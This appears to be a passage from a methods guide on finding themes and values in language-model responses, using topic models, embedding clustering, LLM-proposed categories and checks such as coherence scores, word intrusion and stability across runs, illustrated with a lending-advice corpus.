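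The prompts may explain some of the other differences. The booklet asked for whatever came to mind, while Gemini's prompt asked for creative answers about attractions, sights and events on a long weekend with friends. Hot chicken and bachelorette parties are reasonable answers to that request. The comparison of topics also covers only one model at one setting, and the associations are only a few words long. Because the researchers fitted two separate topic models, they had to match the topics by eye. A single topic model fitted to both sets, with the source of each response as a covariate, would have given a numerical difference for each topic. It might still not have worked well here, since words such as "gumboscented" would probably have formed topics that only Gemini used.

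France and Albinsson recommend language models for generating ideas and piloting studies. They warn against using the models' responses to estimate how common a belief is among people, for example to conclude that 30% of consumers consider casinos central to Las Vegas.

### How far the prompt fixes the topic

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), McGee, Smith and Cabrera gave 90 questions from four statistics exams to 15 language models and fit a single structural topic model to all 1,350 explanations they collected. The topic model had 20 topics, with the language model, the exam, the type of question and the presence of an image as covariates. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 55% for Gemini 2.0 to 78% for Grok 4.3, but the topic shares of all 15 language models were nearly identical. In a second analysis of the multiple-choice questions alone, topic shares also did not differ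 between correct and incorrect answers.

McGee and colleagues conclude that the models share a conceptual organisation of statistical reasoning and differ mainly in how reliably they apply it. That may be true, but the topics are weak evidence for it, because all the models answered the same questions, and an explanation of a histogram will contain "histogram" and "skewed" whether the answer is right or wrong. Topic names such as "Histogram Interpretation" and "Confidence Interval Interpretation" could equally describe groups of exam questions. The researchers reply that the topics are not just the vocabulary of single questions, since 18 of the 20 appear in more than one question. But a histogram topic would also appear in more than one question if the exam had several questions about histograms, and the 11 questions linked to that topic all come from one exam.

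The same study did find differences when it compared the wording of answers to each question separately. It scored similarity from 0 (no shared vocabulary) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions), giving rarer words more weight. Pairs of models from the same developer averaged 0.510, and pairs from different developers averaged 0.481. The gap of 0.029 is small, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.021 to 0.037, excludes zero. Comparing answers to the same question holds the subject constant, which makes differences in wording visible.

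When prompts leave the subject open, models differ much more. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 openly available models short openings such as "Actually," without the usual formatting that marks a conversation with a user. They collected 256,000 texts and used a language model, rather than word counts, to label the subject of each one. The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of texts and mathematics in 24.6%. The Llama models wrote most often about literature, in 9.1% of texts. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.

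With the usual conversation format, the models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss. Even when models choose the subject freely, their choice has no obvious connection with their values or ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest rate of any model family, but Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse than the others on legal tests. In ordinary use the user chooses the subject, so a large topic about family in the lending corpus mostly shows that the researcher asked about brothers.

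### Why a topic is not a value

LDA and the structural topic model ignore word order. Suppose one response is "Lend him the money. Do not put your savings first." and another is "Do not lend him the money. Put your savings first." The two responses give opposite advice with the same ten words. If everything else about them is the same, each model must assign both responses the same topic shares, however many topics the researcher chooses.

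Real responses are longer and rarely match word for word, but the problem remains. Many standard lists of common words to remove include "not", so researchers often drop it before fitting the model. Keeping it helps only a little, because the count doesn't show which verb it negates. A researcher could treat frequent pairs such as "not lend" as single words, as France and Albinsson did with "hot chicken", but that would still miss advice against lending that doesn't use "not", such as "I would think twice before lending him anything".

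The immigration experiment shows the same gap in human writing. Two research assistants had coded the answers for fear, anger and other emotions. One answer coded as fearful listed worries about welfare, schools, jobs and crime, and the topic model gave it a high share of the topic on those subjects. Another answer, also coded as fearful, called for border control and deporting some immigrants, and its share of that topic was low. The topic shares still correlated with the human codes across answers, because frightened people tended to write about certain subjects. Roberts and colleagues explain that the topics separate documents from one another and so need not match categories such as fear. In the lending corpus, a family topic might correlate with family duty in the same way, but a researcher would have to read and label responses to find out.

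### What topic models are good for

A topic model is most useful for deciding what to read. The *stm* package can list the responses with the highest share of a given topic, and its guide recommends reading them as well as the topic's top words. In the lending corpus, the researcher could read the twenty responses from each assistant with the largest share of the family topic. If A's responses urge the user to help and B's urge her to protect herself, the researcher has found a difference in values by reading 40 responses instead of 20,000.

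A topic can also show that the researcher's list of categories is incomplete. If "husband", "joint" and "account" form a topic, the list probably needs a category for the husband. A topic full of "gambling" and "addiction" may instead point to a fault in the prompts, such as too many that mention a brother who gambles. Newer topic models count features of a language model's internal activity instead of words, which may preserve more of the meaning. Plain word counts still take little enough computation to try on any corpus. The researcher can put the themes they find into a first draft of the codebook and define "urges the loan" and "advises against it" as separate labels there.

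## Clustering responses by meaning

Unlike a word count, an embedding can reflect word order, so it can distinguish advice to lend from advice not to lend. But clustering the embeddings of 20,000 responses about lending won't necessarily sort them by the values they express, because the clusters follow whatever varies most between the texts, which may be the subject, the layout or the phrasing.

### Measuring similarity

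An embedding model turns any text into a list of fixed length, typically several hundred numbers. Researchers usually compare two such lists, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two lengths when each list is pictured as an arrow. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity.

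Two texts can have very similar embeddings and still disagree. "You should lend your brother the money" and "You should not lend your brother the money" share a subject and nearly all their words, so many embedding models place them close together. *Concept Induction* (2024), which introduces a text-analysis tool called LLooM, warns that embedding distances still reflect low-level text similarity more than human judgments of meaning. Clusters therefore often form around surface features.

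The researcher also has to decide how much text to embed at a time. A single embedding of a long response blends its themes, much as LDA can merge them. Embedding each sentence separately keeps the themes apart, and the researcher can still record which response each sentence came from. However, a sentence such as "That would be a mistake" means little without the sentences around it.

### k-means

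The simplest common clustering method is k-means, which divides texts into $k$ clusters, a number that the researcher chooses. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between the texts and the centres of their clusters:

$$\min_{C_1, \ldots, C_k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x_i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, $C_j$ is a cluster, and $\mu_j$ is its centre, the average of its embeddings. The software picks $k$ starting centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, reassigns the texts, and repeats until no text changes cluster.

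Suppose five responses lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 6, 9 and 10, and the software starts with two centres, at 1 and 2. The response at 1 joins the first centre and the other four join the second, which moves to their average, 6.75. The response at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres move to 1.5 and 8.33, and no response changes cluster after that.

K-means assigns every text to a cluster, so the response at 6 joins those at 9 and 10 even though it is not very close to them. As with LDA, the result depends on the starting point, so researchers usually try several and keep the result with the lowest total. The formula uses ordinary distance rather than cosine similarity. If the researcher first scales every embedding to length 1, the squared distance between two texts equals $2(1 - \cos)$, so the two measures rank pairs of texts in the same order.

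### Density-based clustering

Density-based methods group texts that are crowded together and leave isolated texts out. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of texts, minPts. A text is a core text if at least minPts texts, including itself, lie within $\varepsilon$ of it. DBSCAN links core texts that lie within $\varepsilon$ of one another into a cluster, then adds any other text within $\varepsilon$ of a core text. The remaining texts are outliers.

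With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of two texts, DBSCAN puts the responses at 1 and 2 in one cluster and those at 9 and 10 in another, and leaves the response at 6 as an outlier. The radius affects the number of clusters, which the researcher does not set directly. At a radius of 4, all five responses link into one cluster.

One radius rarely suits a whole corpus, because stock phrases lie very close together while a theme that a model expresses in many ways is more spread out. HDBSCAN examines a range of radii and keeps the clusters that persist over much of it, so it can find both tight and loose clusters.

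Leaving out outliers makes clusters easier to interpret but can distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each discuss repayment in 3,000 of their 10,000 responses. B nearly always uses the same sentence, so 2,800 of its responses join the repayment cluster, while A varies its phrasing and only 1,200 of its responses join. Counting only the clustered responses would make B seem to raise repayment more than twice as often as A. Researchers who compare models this way should at least report each model's share of outliers.

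### BERTopic

Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, combined these tools into a package that many researchers now use in place of LDA. It works in four steps.

1. It computes an embedding of each document.
2. It shortens the embeddings with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring texts close together while using far fewer numbers. In hundreds of dimensions, the nearest and farthest texts can be almost equally far away, which makes crowded areas hard to find.
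3. It clusters the shortened embeddings with HDBSCAN.
4. It describes each cluster by the words that are unusually common in it.

For the last step, the software treats all the documents in a cluster as one long document and gives each word a weight:

$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in cluster $c$, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose the clusters in the lending corpus average 200,000 words. "Brother" occurs 2,000 times in one cluster and 50,000 times overall, while "agreement" occurs 1,500 times in the same cluster and 2,000 times overall. The weight of "brother" is $2{,}000 \times \ln 5$, or about 3,200, and that of "agreement" is $1{,}500 \times \ln 101$, or about 6,900. "Agreement" therefore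 ranks higher, although "brother" is more common in the cluster.

These words still come from word counts, so a list such as "agreement, repay, terms" does not show whether the responses recommend a written agreement or call it an insult to the brother. Grootendorst also acknowledges that BERTopic assumes each document has only one topic, which is another reason to split long responses.

BERTopic is newer than LDA but does not always match human categories better. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) compared both with labels that people had given to Wikipedia articles and to summaries of bills in the US Congress. Its main score is close to 0 for random groups and close to 1 for groups that match the labels. With 22 topics on the Wikipedia articles, LDA scored 0.64 and BERTopic 0.58. On the bills, LDA was ahead with 24 topics (0.52 to 0.39) and slightly behind with 79 (0.39 to 0.42).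 BERTopic ran with its default settings, so tuning might have improved its scores. The labels were subjects such as music and education, so the scores do not show how well either method groups text by values.

### Categories proposed by a language model

A language model can also write the categories. In Pham and colleagues' method, TopicGPT, the researcher supplies two example topics, each with a name and a one-sentence description. For each document in a sample of about 1,000, GPT-4 then either picks a topic from the list or adds a new one. The software finds pairs of topics whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and GPT-4 merges those that are near-duplicates. After the software drops rare topics, a cheaper model assigns topics to the full set of documents and quotes a passage to support each choice.

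TopicGPT matched the human labels better than LDA did, scoring 0.74 on the Wikipedia articles and 0.57 on the bills, but its list of topics was less stable than these scores suggest. On the bills, the default run produced 79 topics before merging and pruning. Shuffling the sampled documents produced 118, and using the prompts written for Wikipedia produced 147. The match with human labels hardly changed (0.55 in both cases). Researchers should therefore repeat the process with the documents in a different order before reporting that a corpus contains a certain set of themes.

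Pruning can also remove rare topics. On the bills, it removed "Culture", which applied to only 23 of 32,661 documents. That may not matter in a survey of legislation, but advice to hide the loan from the user's husband might appear in just ten lending responses and still be the most important finding.

LLooM, the tool in *Concept Induction*, combines clustering with a language model.

1. **Distil.** The model extracts relevant quotations from each text and condenses them into a few bullet points of five to eight words.
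2. **Cluster.** HDBSCAN groups the bullet points from all the texts, so one text can contribute to several clusters.
3. **Synthesise.** The model looks for patterns in each cluster and writes a name and a test question for each pattern. It does not have to find one label that fits the whole cluster.
4. **Score.** The model applies every question to every text, on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".
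5. **Loop.** The software can repeat the process on texts that match no concept, or only concepts so generic that they fit at least half the corpus.

The researcher can steer LLooM with a phrase such as "reasons for or against lending". For the lending corpus, it might then produce a concept called "protecting the relationship" with the question "Does the response argue that a loan could damage the relationship?" Because the question states when the concept applies, it can serve as a first draft of a codebook entry. Huang and colleagues also grouped categories that a language model had proposed, arranging 3,307 values from Claude's conversations in a hierarchy.

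In 496 social media posts about feminism, BERTopic found topics that mostly followed keywords such as "women", "rights" and "power". LLooM, working from a sample of up to 200 posts, also found attitudes, such as criticism of feminism and men's sense of unfair treatment. BERTopic left 44% of posts without a topic, while LLooM left 9.5% without a concept. This comparison favours LLooM, because a post had up to 20 chances to match a concept but could join only one BERTopic cluster. LLooM missed four of BERTopic's eight topics, including patriarchy and unequal pay, so using both methods is safer than replacing one with the other.

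### Recurring reasons in political answers

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find values by clustering models' own writing. They gave six openly available models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. Each prompt combined one of 21 descriptions of a person, such as "far left" or a given age or nationality, with one of 20 ways of asking, which gave 420 variants of each proposition and 156,240 responses in total. Half the ways of asking required the model to choose from fixed answers, and the other half let it write freely, for example as a blogger or a guest on a podcast.

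The researchers looked for tropes, which they define as recurrent themes that can be traced to a single idea. They used about 70,000 of the free-text responses. For each proposition, they used a language model to separate supporting from opposing responses, then split both groups into sentences, which gave about 570,000 sentences in all. They clustered the sentences with DBSCAN, using a cosine-distance radius of 0.15 and a minimum of eight texts.

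They then discarded outliers, as well as clusters that had fewer than ten sentences or more than half the sentences in their group. These steps removed 95% of the sentences. The sentence closest to the centre of each remaining cluster became that cluster's candidate trope, and GPT-4o-mini removed candidates that gave no reason, such as "I agree with the proposition". The final set had 584 tropes, with a median of 18 sentences each.

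Tropes add to stance scores by showing the reasons a model gives for the side it takes. Most tropes appeared in responses from at least two models, and models with a common origin, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, tended to share more of them. The wording can also overlap. Llama 3 and Zephyr, which is built on a Mistral model, both wrote that "we must work towards creating a more equitable" society with opportunities for everyone "regardless of their background". The measure of overlap counts only whether a trope appears, not how often, so a trope about recognising love regardless of gender counts as fully shared even though it appeared 6 times for Llama 2 and 59 times for Llama 3.

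Wright and colleagues found that telling models to answer as a far-left or far-right person could dramatically change their stances when they had to pick a fixed answer. In the free text on social values, however, the same 32 tropes appeared under far-left, mainstream and far-right personas, including the argument that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances. They conclude that stance scores can hide similarities in the reasons that models give.

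That conclusion needs qualifying because the researchers clustered supporting and opposing responses separately. All the sentences in a trope therefore come from responses that the judge had placed on the same side of the same proposition, so the method could not have found a reason shared by opposite answers. The shared tropes show that far-left and far-right personas sometimes took the same side for the same reason. The personas may also have disagreed less in free text, which could explain some of the contrast with the fixed answers.

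A radius of 0.15 is also strict. A model that gave the same reason in a thousand different ways might produce no trope, so the method partly measures how repetitive a model's phrasing is. The researchers describe the method as sensitive to its settings. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may vary their phrasing more.

### When clusters follow the format

More recently, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) used less preparation in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They collected 6,637 questions in ten domains, including gun control, immigration and medical ethics, and fed them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the last word or word fragment of each question, they recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers inside it as it processes a text. They then ran k-means on each domain with two to eight clusters and chose the number of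 clusters by silhouette score. This score is close to 1 when texts lie much nearer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, and close to 0 when clusters overlap.

A two-cluster solution scored best in all ten domains, but the silhouette scores were only 0.09 to 0.26. The researchers inspected the clusters and found that one split separated yes/no from open-ended questions and another separated narrow factual from broad policy questions, but neither matched the values at stake. The cluster centres were also nearly the same across domains, with cosine similarities above 0.90, so the clusters probably reflect general features of how people ask questions.

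The k-means formula helps to explain this because it squares distances. Suppose a change of format moves an activation by 10 units and a change of value moves it by 1. The squares are 100 and 1, so splitting the texts by format reduces the total squared distance within clusters far more than splitting them by value. The activations can therefore differ by value with almost no effect on the clusters.

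Pan and colleagues did find evidence that the activations contain information about values. For a separate set of 1,255 questions about climate, they used a language model to label which of four values each question involved, then trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from the activations. The average F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.78. The score for accuracy, one of the four values, was 0.93, but this is unimpressive because 91% of the questions involved accuracy, so always answering "yes" would score about 0.95. The score of 0.65 for social justice is better evidence, since always answering "yes" would score only about 0.43.

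This experiment used questions rather than responses, and only one layer of one fairly small model, so it does not rule out finding values by clustering responses. It does suggest that Wright and colleagues got clusters of reasons because they had already fixed the proposition and the stance, split the text into sentences, and removed clusters without an argument. A researcher with the lending corpus could do the same by clustering sentences only from responses that answer one version of the prompt and give the same recommendation. Those sentences would then differ mostly in their reasons and phrasing.

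### Embeddings trained to represent values

Another option is to change the embedding. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, trained an embedding model called UniVaR that is meant to keep information about values and drop everything else. They started with 87 values from surveys and theories of human values and used language models to write questions about them, such as whether to work overtime or delegate. After filtering, they had 4,296 questions, each with four paraphrases, which they translated into 25 languages. They collected answers from 15 language models and used those from eight as training data. To remove obvious traces of language, they translated every question and answer into English.

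They assumed that one model answering in one language has one set of values, so ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese count as two different sources. In training, UniVaR receives two sets of questions and answers from the same source and has to match them, while telling them apart from sets that come from other sources. Its loss, which training reduces, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(Z_1^{(i)}, Z_2^{(i)})/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(Z_1^{(i)}, Z_2^{(j)})/\tau)}$$

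where $Z_1^{(i)}$ and $Z_2^{(i)}$ are the embeddings of the two sets in pair $i$, $B$ is the number of pairs in a batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Take a batch of four pairs. If all similarities are equal, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the correct match has a scaled similarity of 2 and the other three have 0, the fraction rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. Because every source answers the same pool of questions, the topic does not help to identify the match. Anything that stays constant across a source's answers does help, whether it is a value or a habit of style.

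In their main test, Cahyawijaya and colleagues used new questions from three established surveys and a large dataset of values. For each answer, they used the 50 most similar answers to guess which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced it. Guesses based on UniVaR were right 20.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the best general-purpose embedding and 0.8% for random guessing. On questions that do not involve values, such as requests for code, UniVaR's accuracy fell to about 2.6%, which they take as evidence that UniVaR captures values and little else.

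The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test measures how well an embedding identifies the source, and nobody checked the embeddings against human labels of values. Accuracy may also have fallen because UniVaR, which trained only on questions about values, learned how each model hedges or gives advice, and responses to requests for code contain little of either. UniVaR's advantage was smaller when the researchers trained a simple classifier on each embedding. It then identified the source 18.7% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the best general-purpose embedding.

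In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether to take an experimental vaccine. In English, ChatGPT replies that, as an AI assistant, it cannot give personal medical advice, and suggests asking a doctor. In Chinese, it recommends getting vaccinated. The researchers interpret the difference as freedom of choice versus social responsibility, but the English answer could just as well be a standard disclaimer, which would reflect a habit rather than a value.

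Translation may leave traces in the embeddings too. In a separate test, the researchers tried to identify the original language of European Parliament speeches from embeddings of their English translations. They succeeded less often with UniVaR's embeddings (8.4%) than with general-purpose ones (12.3% to 17.6%). When they presented the sentences as questions and answers, the format UniVaR was trained on, its figure rose to 17.1%. Some of the cultural patterns in UniVaR's embeddings, such as the closeness of Chinese, Japanese and Korean answers, could therefore come from translation rather than shared values.

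UniVaR probably ignores topic better than a general-purpose embedding does, but its tests do not separate values from style. A more direct test would have one model express different values in the same style, then the same value in different styles, and check that the embeddings change mainly when the values change. Even an embedding that passed would show only that A's and B's answers about lending differ, not which values explain the difference.

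## Checking whether topics and clusters are sound

K-means and LDA produce as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not the corpus contains that many themes. Suppose a researcher fits LDA with 40 topics to the 20,000 lending responses, and the top words of one topic are "family", "brother", "support", "loyalty" and "help". Before reporting that A writes more about family loyalty than B does, the researcher should check that the words belong together, that the responses assigned to the topic share the theme, and that the topic reappears when LDA is run again. The difference between A and B should also hold in responses that were not used to find the topic.

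### Coherence scores

The cheapest check is a coherence score, which software computes from how often a topic's top words occur near each other. The most common one is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words $w_i$ and $w_j$ it is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

where $P(w_i)$ is the share of short passages, often ten words long, that contain $w_i$, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. The passages come from a reference corpus, which may be Wikipedia or the corpus under study. NPMI is 1 if the two words occur only together, 0 if they meet as often as chance predicts, and negative if they meet less often. A topic's score is usually the average over all pairs of its top words.

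Suppose "repay" occurs in 2% of passages, "agreement" in 1%, and both in 0.5%. They occur together 25 times as often as expected by chance, and their NPMI is $\ln 25 / (-\ln 0.005)$, or 0.61. If "brother" occurs in 20% of passages, "money" in 30%, and both in 8%, the NPMI is only 0.11. NPMI is higher for words that rarely occur without each other, and in model responses such words often come from stock phrases. If "hesitate" and "reach" appear almost exclusively in "don't hesitate to reach out", a topic made of closing pleasantries could score higher than any theme about lending.

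The best-known critique of these scores is *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* by Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021). They reviewed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier methods, but none had systematically asked people to judge the topics. They then fitted LDA and two neural models to Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, and had at least 15 people judge each topic they sampled. One of the neural models, D-VAE, clearly had the best NPMI scores. People rated LDA's topics higher, although D-VAE did better on a second task, word intrusion. About a fifth of the differences found by even the best automated measure did not appear in human judgements.

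Part of the reason is that NPMI tends to give obscure topics high scores. One topic of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "otc", "rev" and "qtr", scored 0.56, but people gave it only 1.6 out of 3. Another, with "city", "mayor" and "officials", scored 0.09, but people gave it 2.5. Across topics, NPMI still correlated positively with human scores, at 0.48 at most, so it can help a researcher decide which topics to inspect first, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models.

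### Word intrusion

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced word intrusion, a test of topics with human readers. Each reader sees a topic's five most probable words shuffled together with an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, and tries to pick it out. In the paper's example, most people quickly pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". The topic's score is the share of readers who find the intruder.

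Suppose eight people see the five family words with "invoice" added, and six of them choose "invoice". The score is 6/8, or 0.75, and random guessing would average 1/6, or 0.17. Rescaling so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 1 gives $(0.75 - 0.17)/(1 - 0.17) = 0.70$. With only eight readers, guessing would produce four or more correct answers about 3% of the time, so among 40 meaningless topics, one would probably score 0.5 or higher before rescaling.

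A score near zero can also be informative. In one topic about legislation, seven of the eight readers chose "taxis", one of the topic's own top words.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which draws topic shares from a logistic normal distribution as the structural topic model does, usually predicted unseen articles best, but readers did worst at finding its intruders. Better statistical fit therefore doesn't guarantee topics that people can interpret, which is a reason to be cautious about choosing the number of topics by how well the model predicts left-out words. The comparison may make the correlated topic model's topics look a little less interpretable than they are, because some of its intruders may have come from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot.

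*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, March 2026) reported an even sharper conflict between automated scores and human readers. The researchers fitted six methods to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and recruited ten philosophy students as annotators, five of whom did word intrusion. They measured coherence automatically with $C_v$, which builds on NPMI. Top2Vec, a clustering method, had the highest coherence (0.72 to 0.80, depending on the number of topics) but the lowest intrusion score (0.693). BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62) and the highest intrusion score (0.900). Each question had five words, so guessing would score 0.20. After rescaling so that guessing scores 0, Top2Vec scores 0.62 and BERTopic 0.88.

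Some questions were easier than others because the intruder was further in meaning from the topic's words. This probably helped both BERTopic and Top2Vec, yet Top2Vec still came last. Correcting for the difference in difficulty lowered BERTopic's score by 1.35 percentage points but did not change the methods' ranking. The confidence intervals were wide, so the evidence against trusting $C_v$ alone is stronger than the evidence for BERTopic.

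The same study also tested whether topics differ from one another. Annotators saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best on this test, so a method can produce distinct topics that are individually hard to read. For the lending corpus, a researcher could use this test to decide whether to keep "loyalty" and "obligation" as separate topics.

### Different readers, different labels

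Readers may agree that a topic's words belong together but disagree about what the topic is about. *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 people to label topics from language-technology papers, US Senate speeches and posts about software design. Each person saw the 25 most probable words of five topics and explained their choice of label. One Senate topic began "freedom religious american history rights" and had "cuba" further down. One participant started from the first two words, called the topic religious freedom in American government, and wasn't sure that "cuba" belonged. Another started from "cuban", "war" and "freedom" and called it the Spanish-American War.

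Hingmire and colleagues call this anchoring, where people settle on a few salient words and then adjust their reading of the others to fit. Some anchors came from the order of the list and others from personal experience or recent news. Participants knew the speeches dated from 2015 to 2017, but some still explained a foreign-policy topic by the later war in Ukraine. One participant labelled a topic about Zika and Planned Parenthood "African Aid".

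A language model's coherence ratings did not reveal these disagreements. GPT-3.5, when told about the task and the dataset, gave the maximum rating of 3 to both the freedom topic and one about student loans. People's assessments of the student loan topic were much more consistent (0.96, where 1 is full agreement) than those of the freedom topic (0.45). The study is small, and a single researcher coded the explanations, but the examples are enough to show that one analyst's label is weak evidence of what a topic contains.

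Participants saw only words, and reading the documents can change the label completely. Hingmire and colleagues cite two topics from a survey on immigration that share five of their top ten words. Researchers who had read the answers labelled one as some jail time followed by deportation, and the other as deportation without prison. In the lending corpus, at least two people should independently read responses from both assistants before giving a topic a label such as "family loyalty".

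### Applying a topic to new documents

Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of reading into a test in *PROXANN*. The test follows what researchers do with a topic in practice, which is to infer a category from some of the documents and then apply it to others.

1. **Label.** An annotator reads seven documents that rank high in the topic, along with its 15 top words, and writes a label for the category.
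2. **Fit.** The annotator reads seven further documents from across the topic's range and rates how well each fits the label, from 1 to 5. One document with almost no share of the topic is always included as a control.
3. **Rank.** The annotator puts these documents in order of how well they represent the category.

If the topic is sound, the annotator's order should resemble the topic model's. The researchers measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the two orders on every pair of documents. Seven documents make 21 pairs, so if the orders match on 16 pairs and differ on five, $\tau = (16 - 5)/21 = 0.52$.

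This test can expose a topic that mixes opposing advice, which word intrusion would miss because the five family words would pass whichever advice the responses gave. Suppose the seven lending responses in the first step all urge the user to help her brother, and the annotator writes "duty to help family". If the next set includes B's warnings about giving in to family pressure, with an equally high share of the topic, the annotator will give them low ratings and $\tau$ will fall.

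The team applied the test to LDA (in a software package called MALLET), a neural topic model called CTM, and BERTopic. They used Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills in the US Congress, and sampled eight topics per method from each collection. MALLET's document scores matched human judgement best, followed by CTM and then BERTopic, which had some topics whose scores correlated negatively with human judgement. BERTopic probably did worse partly because it places each document in a single cluster and so misses documents that also belong elsewhere. MALLET sometimes assigned a document entirely to a poorly fitting topic because no other topic fit better. The sample was small, and BERTopic ran with its default settings.

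BERTopic came last here but first in Prouteau and colleagues' intrusion test. The two tests used different collections, and one examines a topic's words while the other examines its documents. The documents matter more for a claim about how often A and B express something.

Annotators agreed much more on Wikipedia than on the bills. Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.55 to 0.71 for the Wikipedia fit ratings and 0.31 to 0.37 for the bills. It rose to 0.80 for groups built from Wikipedia's own category labels. This suggests that the instructions were clear enough and that much of the disagreement probably came from the topics.

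The researchers also gave the steps to language models, splitting the ranking into comparisons of two documents at a time. To test whether a model could stand in for a human annotator, they left out one annotator at a time and checked whether the model or that person came closer to the remaining annotators. For fit ratings of single documents, the probability that GPT-4o mini was at least as close as the left-out person was 0.56 on Wikipedia and 0.65 on the bills. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was only 0.22 and 0.30. The figures for the bills may be higher partly because the human annotators agreed so little there, which makes it easier for a model to do as well as a randomly chosen person.

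Ranking whole topics from best to worst was harder. The table shows how closely several rankings matched the one based on human fit ratings, again measured by Kendall's $\tau$.

| Source of the ranking | Wikipedia | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o (mini) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| One human, compared with the others | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The standard deviations are 0.09 to 0.17, so the ranking of the two language models is uncertain, but NPMI was essentially unrelated to human judgement. A language model is a reasonable substitute for one annotator in this test, but it does not replace a group, because disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a bad topic. The researchers call this the method's main limitation.

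### Stability

A topic that passes these tests might still be an accident of one run. The simplest way to find out is to change the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, and fit the model again. Cluster 4 in one run may be cluster 11 in the next, so researchers often compare pairs of responses instead of cluster numbers. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting both responses together or by keeping them apart. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, corrects this for chance:

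$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{n_{\text{both}} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_1 + n_2) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pairs that each run puts together, $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number that both runs put together, $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $E$ is the overlap expected by chance.

Suppose the first run groups six responses as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Of the 15 pairs, the first run joins six, the second joins seven, and both join four. Both keep another six apart, so the plain Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. By chance, both runs would join an average of $6 \times 7 / 15 = 2.8$ pairs, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is $(4 - 2.8)/(6.5 - 2.8) = 0.32$. Moving one response lowered the ARI from 1 to 0.32, although it would have far less effect in a large corpus.

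*TriTopic* (2026) reports an ARI of only about 0.72 between runs of standard clustering software, though the paper promotes a rival method. Overall scores can also hide changes in individual topics. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions that used LDA, coherence was highest with 18 topics for every seed. But when the researchers matched topics between seeds, the average overlap in top words was about 0.34, equivalent to two ten-word lists sharing about five words. They warn that their theme labels describe the result of one seed.

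Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, ran MALLET and four neural topic models ten times each with varied settings, and MALLET's topics changed much less from run to run. They also combined the ten runs by grouping similar topics and averaging them. The combined version matched human categories better than the median single run in 97% of their comparisons, so combining runs is useful when single runs disagree.

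Refitting with new seeds only tests the effect of the software's random choices. To test whether the topics depend on the sample, the researcher can refit the model without a random set of prompts and all their responses. If the family topic disappears without the prompts that mention the user's mother, it probably describes those prompts.

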